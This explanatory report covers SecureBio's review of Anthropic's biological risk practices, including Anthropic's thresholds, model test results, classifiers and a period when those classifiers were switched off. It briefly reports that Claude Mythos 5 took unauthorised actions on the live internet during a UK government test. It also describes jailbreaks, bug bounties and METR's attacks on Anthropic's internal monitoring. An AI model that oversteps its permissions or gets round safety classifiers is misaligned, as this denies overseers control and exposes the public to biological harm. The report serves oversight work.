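# SecureBio's independent review of Anthropic's biological risk practices

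## The October 2026 announcement and the organisations involved

SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophic outbreaks and biological attacks. Its AI team measures whether AI models could help someone cause such a catastrophe. It does part of this work for the companies that build the models, including Anthropic, which develops Claude. In an announcement on 15 October 2026, Anthropic named SecureBio as one of its outside evaluators and said it had begun giving a team from METR, another nonprofit, nearly the same access to its internal systems as an employee has.

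Anthropic says it uses outside evaluators because it cannot show the public everything it knows about its models. Some of that information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic lets evaluators see it and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about it. The problem is acute in biology, where the details needed to check a claim about weapons are often infohazards, true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. Readers who want to judge Anthropic's claims about biological risk therefore rely heavily on the people who have seen the evidence, and need to know on what terms those people saw it.

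### What Anthropic wrote about SecureBio

In the second paragraph of *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes, "We're also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators". The same sentence mentions early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Anthropic's wording doesn't specify SecureBio's role. "Working with" implies that something had already begun, since Anthropic uses "early discussions" for Hugging Face and the others. "Also" puts SecureBio next to METR, but Anthropic mentions "employee-like access" and publication only for METR: "METR will publish the results of its risk assessments." The word "evaluators" could describe several different jobs. An evaluator may run its own tests on a model before its public release (a pre-release assessment), judge whether the evidence supports a company's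 written risk argument (a risk report review), or work inside the company with an employee's tools and information (embedded access). The announcement links to METR's finished reviews and to the announcement of the Accenture partnership, but SecureBio's name links only to its home page.

The Japanese news editor Kanehiro Akinai, in Japanese script 春夏冬 (2026), gives a more specific account in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. According to the article, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the latest of the periodic public documents in which Anthropic argues how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. The article adds that Anthropic will consider moving to an engagement with wider access once SecureBio has finished. It attributes the statement about wider access to Anthropic, but gives no source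 for its description of SecureBio's task. That description probably also comes from the post, which is first in the article's list of sources, but it is still second-hand.

The same article describes three tiers into which Anthropic sorts its evaluators. In the first, Anthropic decides what information a narrow investigation needs, and the evaluator must have Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may ask for redactions in set categories. METR is in the third, with employee-like access and the same publication rights as the second. 春夏冬 reports that all other partners are at an earlier stage, with less information and narrower publication rights. Read literally, that would put SecureBio in the first tier, the only one with narrower publication rights than METR's. This is an inference, as the article does not assign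 SecureBio to a tier.

In July 2026 SecureBio published a pilot review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact. These are the recorded terms of the pilot, and those of the August review, now under way, may differ. The article contains no start date, deadline, list of materials or promise of a published result for the current review.

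### Anthropic, SecureBio and METR

Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose alongside profit. It has an unusual overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described, when the economist Ben Bernanke joined it, as "an independent body that works to hold Anthropic to its mission". Anthropic's policy gives the Trust a part in outside review. The company also keeps some models to itself for a time, which affects how outsiders can review them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, until then the strongest it had announced. Outsiders can test a model on public sale without asking anyone, but for one that exists only inside the company they need its cooperation or have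 to rely on its written account.

SecureBio's young AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* by Mueller and Donoughe (2026), SecureBio's executive director and director of AI. The team's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored questions) that compares models with human virologists. The team also has several non-public benchmarks, and others for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in the documents that accompany their models or in their risk frameworks. Mueller and Donoughe concede that nobody yet knows how a score on such a test relates to real-world danger, and they made that question a focus for 2026.

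The companies are also SecureBio's clients. The team has measured how human experts perform on test questions, checked the quality of evaluations and carried out full pre-release assessments, and it licenses its tests to several frontier developers. For safeguards, it has supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous topics that developers used to filter their models' training data. SecureBio has more recently begun working for governments. It has a biology research contract with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and takes part in a contract to deliver biological evaluations to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation. Mueller and Donoughe describe the European role as "participation", which suggests that SecureBio shares the contract with others.

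Anthropic used SecureBio's work well before October. *SecureBio*, a reference page on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several automated tests that SecureBio helped to develop, including long virology tasks that it built with the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science. Anthropic relied on these tests and drew its own conclusions about chemical and biological risk. In a review of a Risk Report, SecureBio instead judges Anthropic's reasoning, which may include results from tests that SecureBio helped to develop.

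SecureBio's recent work for OpenAI gives an idea of what it can do when a developer provides access to a model. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. With the classifiers (separate programs that screen what goes into or comes out of a model) disabled, one early version rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. No public description of the October arrangement with Anthropic mentions such hands-on testing, so it would be a mistake to assume the same terms apply.

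SecureBio also tests Anthropic's models from outside the company. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular runs of a 542-prompt benchmark that measures which biology questions a model refuses and which it answers. The runs covered models from ten developers, including Anthropic. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37% to 57%. SecureBio presents this tracking as its own project, and the work may well require only ordinary access to the developers' models.

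METR, the third organisation, began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit under its present name in December 2023. It studies whether AI systems acting on their own can carry out long tasks, speed up AI research or evade the people who supervise them. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

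METR has a much longer history with Anthropic than SecureBio does, at least as a reviewer. Its list of publications includes a review of a pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, a second sabotage review in March 2026, and a review in May of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Two reviews of the August Risk Report followed, on misalignment (20 October) and automated research (5 November). SecureBio published one pilot over roughly the same period. METR has also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find weak points, and it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

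METR (2026) issued the May review in two versions, an original and an update, with an appendix on the review process and the differences between them. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in ways the updated review already anticipated, and committed to publishing again if the revisions affected its opinion. A report can therefore change while it is being reviewed, so readers need to know which version a verdict applies to.

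### The policy behind the reviews

SecureBio is reviewing a document produced under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards and reports that different model capabilities call for. For biology, the policy uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers significant help with novel ones. Anthropic writes the RSP and has amended it several times in 2026.

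Anthropic published its first Risk Report alongside version 3 of the policy in February 2026, to evaluate "the degree to which Anthropic's AI systems pose catastrophic risk". It publishes a new report every three to six months. The August report is 186 pages long and is structured as an argument. The chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, makes eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, followed by a section on limitations and an overall assessment of risk. A reviewer can accept the conclusion of such a chapter and still reject one of its claims.

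A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to describe that model's tests and safeguards. The Risk Report covers the company's models together, including unreleased ones, as of a certain date. That date was 15 July 2026 for the misalignment chapter of the August report. If the chemical and biological chapter uses the same date, SecureBio's review will cover Anthropic's position in mid-July and exclude any model Anthropic trained afterwards.

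In version 3 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of the reports, as quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. This is a promise of effort, which Anthropic could keep without any particular review taking place. Version 3.2 followed on 29 April 2026. Signal and Syntax, a site of short AI briefings, says it gives the Trust, Anthropic's independent governance body, a bigger role in external review.

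The August Risk Report lists five groups of changes to the RSP since the previous report. Two revise capability thresholds, including the one for novel biological and chemical weapons, and a third concerns the dates the reports cover. The other two, in sections 1.3.4 ("Redaction scope and transparency") and 1.3.5 ("Governance and review changes around Risk Reports"), relate to outside review. According to a news summary on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic must now disclose any redactions in its public Risk Reports and may split the review of an unredacted report among several outside reviewers. The option to split the review and the Trust's new role probably both belong under section 1.3.5.

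Reviews may be split between organisations, and METR has since taken the chapters on misalignment and automated research, while SecureBio has taken the one on chemical and biological weapons. This split makes sense because METR specialises in autonomous systems, and few organisations combine that expertise with virology. It also means the public has one specialist reviewer to rely on for the biological chapter.

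The Trust can demand an outside audit but had still not done so in August. Constantin (2026) noted this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, written for the technology site The Next Web, as did Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. SecureBio's pilot had already appeared by August, so no demand from the Trust can have prompted it.

SecureBio's current review looks voluntary too, though this is an inference. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic ended the October post by saying it had let evaluators in voluntarily and calling on every frontier AI company to do the same. But the RSP has rules for reviews of unredacted reports, so it presumably makes such reviews compulsory in some circumstances, and the Trust could have made a request after August without announcing it. Anthropic has not said whether any clause of the RSP covers SecureBio's work. If the work is voluntary, Anthropic can narrow or end it without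 breaching its own policy.

### From the September essay to the October post

In the weeks before the September commitments, Anthropic was dealing with security incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The model was running without its cyber safeguards for the test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it was analysing this case and one other, and that it planned an independent review with METR. This was a familiar kind of outside review, which a company invites after something goes wrong.

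Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September, argued for slowing the pace of AI development and committed Anthropic to having third-party evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei modelled this on banking supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than anyone outside can. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging to do the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

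Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence before 15 October. Anthropic summarised the Accord in one clause, writing that the companies that signed "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". This is a much weaker commitment than the one in Amodei's essay. A company could meet it by commissioning a review of a single chapter, so SecureBio's work would count towards the Accord on almost any reading. It would not fulfil the promise in the essay, because nothing on record gives SecureBio a place inside Anthropic. A similar gap appeared at OpenAI, which signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and presented them as its way of honouring the Accord. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged.

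The partnership with Accenture, the consulting company, came on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes evaluating and red-teaming models (attacking them to find weaknesses), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the expected investment as at least $1 billion from each company over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the evaluation, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. The published scope contains nothing specific to biology. SecureBio is the only evaluator Anthropic has named that specialises in biology.

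That announcement also contains Anthropic's clearest definition of embedded evaluators. Anthropic wrote that they will work inside AI companies, observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. It contrasts them with "today's external evaluators". By this definition, SecureBio was still an external evaluator in October, when it was reading a chapter of a report and had the prospect of wider access later. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

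The October post came four weeks after the Accenture announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings but kept the right to require certain redactions. No comparable details of staff, equipment or workspace have come out for SecureBio. Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent.

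## How Anthropic decides whether a model is dangerous in biology

Anthropic's case on biological risk, which SecureBio reviewed, depends on whether its models have reached the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. Anthropic decides this itself, using evidence that ranges from automated tests to the opinions of a few specialists.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and then use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage but need not be new. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

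A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing them. Anthropic explains this with an imaginary team that has, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic's figure is "hundreds"). The model crosses CB-2 if it lets the team get from design to deployment without that specialist, and the weapon could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic also suggests comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, which keeps the threshold from rising as scientists get used to working with AI.

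This wording dates from 26 May 2026, when version 3.3 of the RSP took effect. Section 1.3.2 of Anthropic's August Risk Report covers the change. In its February report, Anthropic had described the threat as moderately resourced actors, including expert-backed teams, using novel weapons to do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, partly because it judged that the model could not yet "provide uplift" to well-resourced actors. The new wording also counts weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, but it requires a model to replace a rare specialist, whereas a useful boost to the team used to be enough.

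Anthropic said it made the revision to "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz considered substitution a reasonable main scenario but worried about "looking only at that path".

For a model at CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, bug bounties for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and security against theft of the model. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet a tougher standard for CB-2, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal a model, but it says it cannot commit to following that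 standard alone.

Neither threshold requires Anthropic to stop training or selling a model, or to bring in an outside reviewer. The RSP requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or if the Trust requests a review.

### A case between the thresholds

Suppose a well-funded group with several trained biologists wants to develop a weapon that is partly new. A model saves them months of work and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields, though they still have to choose the approach and reject the model's bad ideas. The model makes the group more dangerous, but neither CB-1 nor CB-2 covers this case. CB-1 is meant for people with a basic technical background, and these biologists have much more than that. The model falls short of CB-2 because it hasn't substituted for a world-leading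 specialist.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If Anthropic had still been asking about uplift, as it did in February, it would have had trouble clearing this model. However, the February description also required harm far beyond that of COVID-19.

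Anthropic treated the threshold as uncrossed but tightened its safeguards anyway. It launched Fable 5, the version for general use, with almost all biology queries blocked, and explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that dangerous work can easily pass for ordinary research. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* treats this as evidence that companies make many of their real decisions before a threshold is clearly crossed. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how much a model eases particular bottlenecks.

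Mowshowitz expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold, even when it technically has not. This is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The result was cautious, but Anthropic added the extra protection at its own discretion, and a threshold is supposed to determine in advance which protections a model needs.

### The automated tests of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how Anthropic combines the evidence. Anthropic concluded that the model should count as having CB-1 capabilities but does not cross the CB-2 threshold. The automated test results were as follows.

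| Test | Related threshold | Anthropic's mark for notable ability | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.221, the average of human experts | 0.58 |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | CB-1 | All 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| RNA sequence design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants | Exceeded |
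| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

SecureBio built or helped to build the tests for CB-1. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA screening test because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work in a laboratory. Anthropic takes the CB-1 results together to mean that the model "may cross" the threshold, and doesn't try to determine whether it does. This caution goes back to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of its protections for that model as a "precautionary and provisional action". Since Anthropic already applies the protections, another high score on a CB-1 test changes little.

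The tests for CB-2 matter more, and only the RNA task compares the model with people. Anthropic ran it with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that has given the same challenge to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Participants receive RNA sequences, each with a numerical score, but are not told what the score measures. They must predict the scores of further sequences, then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno's data are unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

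The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The models had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and each model made eight attempts. Anthropic set two thresholds for a model's average score, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the top human score. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th-percentile threshold on both parts of the task. On the prediction part, it also passed the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" on this kind of work.

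In another version of the task, the models had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from attempts by an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier models had improved on most measures, but little or not at all on overall prediction. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, which suggests that it is better at learning from previous attempts.

Mythos 5.1 did well on both CB-2 tests, but Anthropic still put it below CB-2. Anthropic describes each test as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". A poor score would suggest that a model is far from the threshold, but human judges have to decide whether a model with a good score has reached it.

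### Experts and teams

For the red-teaming, Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate the uplift it provided. Most used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the trained refusals. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). A score of 4 is the closest the process comes to a numerical test for CB-2.

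No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also rated Mythos 5 judged Mythos 5.1 equal or worse. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The experts nonetheless rated the scenarios as largely feasible.

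They found the model strong on literature and logistics, and weak in ways that a novice might miss. Its first plans were too optimistic, though it readily revised them when someone objected. Some of its figures were guesses, and it kept returning to the same design however people prompted it. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. In-house science fellows, who red-teamed a model for the first time, had a similar experience. The model contributed much to their designs, but the plans were only marginally feasible, and the fellows had to use their own expertise to get useful answers.

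An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it. The system card for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, lists two such trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names uplift trials among its methods but reports no comparison of people with and without the model. It says it may skip such trials for models that do not advance the capability frontier.

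The nearest substitute was a tabletop exercise with a defensive task, which Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group. Five PhD biologists, each paired with a language model specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and one generalist team beat an expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

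Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This casts some doubt on the verdict on CB-2, because that threshold concerns replacing specialists. But only five teams took part, and they produced only written plans. There was also no group working without the model, so nobody can say how much of the generalists' success came from it. The experts in plant disease also noticed that the model had failed to flag a conflict between parts of a plan, the sort of mistake that could cause a real project to fail.

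### The verdict

Anthropic gave four weaknesses as its reasons for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The model rarely produces new ideas, and its strategic judgement is poor because it accepts the user's framing of a problem. It sometimes misstates the findings of papers that it cites correctly. Its technical plans can be overconfident or ignore limits such as available laboratory space. Anthropic says that better prompting and software reduce these problems, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remain.

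Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version the experts tested than in the finished model. If so, the red-teaming made Mythos 5.1 look further from CB-2 than it is. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and still considers the results relevant, though with modestly less confidence. It also gave Fable 5.1 the same wide biological safeguards as Fable 5.

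Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and on the deployment plans that follow from it. They have no formula for turning the scores into a decision. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its argument relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

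### What outside critics objected to

Outside critics who reviewed the public evidence in September 2026 agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they objected to how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

The critics thought the decision relied too heavily on a few people. Only three experts rated the chemical scenarios, and the critics suspected that the whole panel had fewer than ten members. They also warned that slow expert grading will become impractical as models improve faster, and noted that Anthropic had added no automated test for CB-2 since May. Anthropic relies on experts because short, carefully chosen tests can miss how a generally more capable model helps with real research. That is a good reason to use experts, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic used so few. One of the three chemists gave a model 0 and the other two ranked it with a knowledgeable specialist,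 so the outcome depended a lot on whom Anthropic asked.

The critics also suspected that the model could have done better on the RNA task than Anthropic's test showed. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Their own prices imply a gap of 6 to 15 times, since two to three hours of a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour costs $300 to $750, while a million tokens cost $50. But money is an odd way to compare a person with a model. Showing how the model's score changes as its budget grows, which the critics also requested, would be more useful.

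Anthropic does not defend the token limit. The two-hour limit gives the models about as much time as the humans had, and the 24-hour version gives some idea of what the models could do with a larger budget. But that version also supplied reports from earlier attempts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the budget. A higher score would probably not have changed Anthropic's conclusion, because Mythos 5.1 had already done well on the task and Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for other reasons.

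The critics' last objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although METR had tested the model for autonomy before release. They wanted, at a minimum, an outside reader who could see the unpublished evidence and ask questions, as SecureBio could in its pilot. They thought Anthropic's own reduced confidence made this more urgent.

Anthropic gives no reason for treating biology differently. It says in general terms that external evaluators contribute to its decisions about risk and release. In the biological work on Mythos 5.1, Dyno graded the RNA task, Frontier Design Group took part in the tabletop exercise, and Anthropic used SecureBio's tests. But Anthropic does not report that any of the three judged whether the evidence supported its conclusion. The RSP allows this, because its rules on external review apply to Risk Reports and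 not to the system cards in which Anthropic gives its conclusion about each new model.

### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to all users, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and described the biological results as a modest improvement all round.

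The team exercise was larger this time, which partly answers the complaint about the number of participants. Sixteen people took part in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 in one about rare earths. Thirteen in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team with phage expertise wrote the highest-rated one. Anthropic found the model very good at literature review and computational analysis, but still poor at telling a new idea from a minor variation on an old one.

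Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic has never said clearly what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The exercise has no cutoff for CB-2, so Anthropic can report steady gains from model to model and reach the same conclusion each time. That conclusion may well be right, but outsiders have no agreed figure to check it against.

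No outside body is known to have assessed the verdict on Mythos 5.2's biological risk. Mowshowitz's account of the system card mentions METR's report on the model's capabilities and, in the alignment section, tests by the UK AI Security Institute, but no outside assessment of biology. SecureBio may have supplied tests, as it did for Mythos 5.1, though that is a guess. Its current review is of the August Risk Report, which predates the verdicts on both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, so the review does not cover either verdict unless Anthropic has widened its scope.

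## Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse and their known failures

Anthropic treats its recent models as able to give the kind of help described in CB-1, so its claim that biological risk is low depends heavily on its safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report discusses the classifiers in section 4.5, which is in the chapter SecureBio is reportedly reviewing. Public accounts of the review don't list its topics, so it is only an inference that SecureBio is looking at the safeguards as well as the models.

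### Refusals, classifiers and bug bounties

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, a model-level safeguard that mainly stops people who ask openly. Anthropic has published little evidence of how well this works in biology. The clearest figure in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) comes from a hacking case. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the user split the work into smaller tasks. SecureBio's BioTIER tracking covers biology.

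The classifiers on Fable 5 are smaller AI systems that learn to tell allowed content from restricted content using a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Because classifiers are separate from the model, a trick that works on Claude may still fail against them. When a classifier flags restricted content, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker in biology and so less useful to an attacker.

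On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten these rules, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 dropped by about 85% in the company's tests. Most questions about health or schoolwork now go through, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5.

The 85% figure measures how much less often the classifier interferes with ordinary users, not how many dangerous requests it misses. On misses, Anthropic says only that it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. A reviewer would want the miss rate before and after the change. As a safety margin, Anthropic had blocked some requests that were very likely harmless. It allowed the extra questions by shrinking that margin, which leaves less room for error.

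Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. The results are hard to interpret, because a month with few reports could mean that the classifiers are strong or that the participants aren't good at finding jailbreaks. Mowshowitz concluded from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubted that even the institute comes close to finding everything attackers could. Anthropic plans to improve its internal red-teaming until it outperforms all the bounty participants combined, but it has tied that goal to its threshold for automated AI research, not to biology.

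Mowshowitz has also criticised Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, single methods that unlock answers to a wide range of forbidden questions. He thinks an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single conversation could matter a great deal. The focus makes sense if a weapons project needs help at many stages, because a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use.

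### Vetted users, account bans and stolen models

Broad classifiers also block legitimate biologists. In August Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development, and promised access for vetted researchers. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. For these users Anthropic relies more on vetting and less on blocking requests. A reviewer would therefore need to see how it checks applicants, how many it rejects and how it monitors those it approves.

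Monitoring can catch misuse that looks harmless in any one conversation, and Anthropic then bans the accounts involved. As evidence that monitoring works, Anthropic reports a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. The sweep found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential, but it doesn't show how much the monitoring misses. Monitoring also requires stored conversations, and some customers use Claude through services that don't keep any.

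The safeguards described so far work only while Anthropic runs the model. Someone who stole the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without classifiers or monitoring. Anthropic protects its weights to the ASL-3 standard, which does not cover attacks by nation-states. Mowshowitz considers that protection inadequate for models this capable. Leaving out nation-states is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for the strong safeguards on Fable 5, which included a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those states are among the actors best able to steal a model.

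Anthropic answers in part that well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so AI gives them little extra help with those. Mowshowitz disagrees because making a task much easier matters even for groups that could already do it. Anthropic agrees that AI could help well-resourced groups with novel weapons.

Another way to take a model's abilities is distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. The new model does not inherit the original's safeguards, and Anthropic found in its own research that it can help people reach dangerous capabilities in biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about the subject. A biology classifier would therefore have little to block in such a campaign. Anthropic has seen no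 distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had left its biological classifiers off for a large group of users for about eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) is the fullest press account, and Mowshowitz gives the same main figures in a reading of the report.

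The users were contractors on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic released its first models with blocking classifiers in May 2025, but nothing on these platforms passed through a classifier until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

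The cause was a traffic marker that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, which should have backed each other up, so flagged traffic, in Anthropic's words, "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The models' trained refusals presumably still worked, since the marker affected only blocking and logging, but neither account confirms this.

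Anthropic also left the vetting of contractors to outside vendors, many of which, it wrote, "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". The Next Web found an admission in a footnote that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. A red-teaming role would have given that person the necessary access.

Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. The gap ended the same month an outside tip alerted the company to another problem on the same platforms. Investigating one may have exposed the other, but this is a guess, since neither account connects them.

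The tip concerned a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use the models directly. They used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. According to The Next Web, nobody took model weights or reached customer data. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that the contractors had used the model for biological weapons and was much more worried about distillation.

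#### What the search found

Because the logging had been off, Anthropic had to review the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent on the platforms during the period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming by others. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but found what Anthropic called a handful of potentially dual-use conversations.

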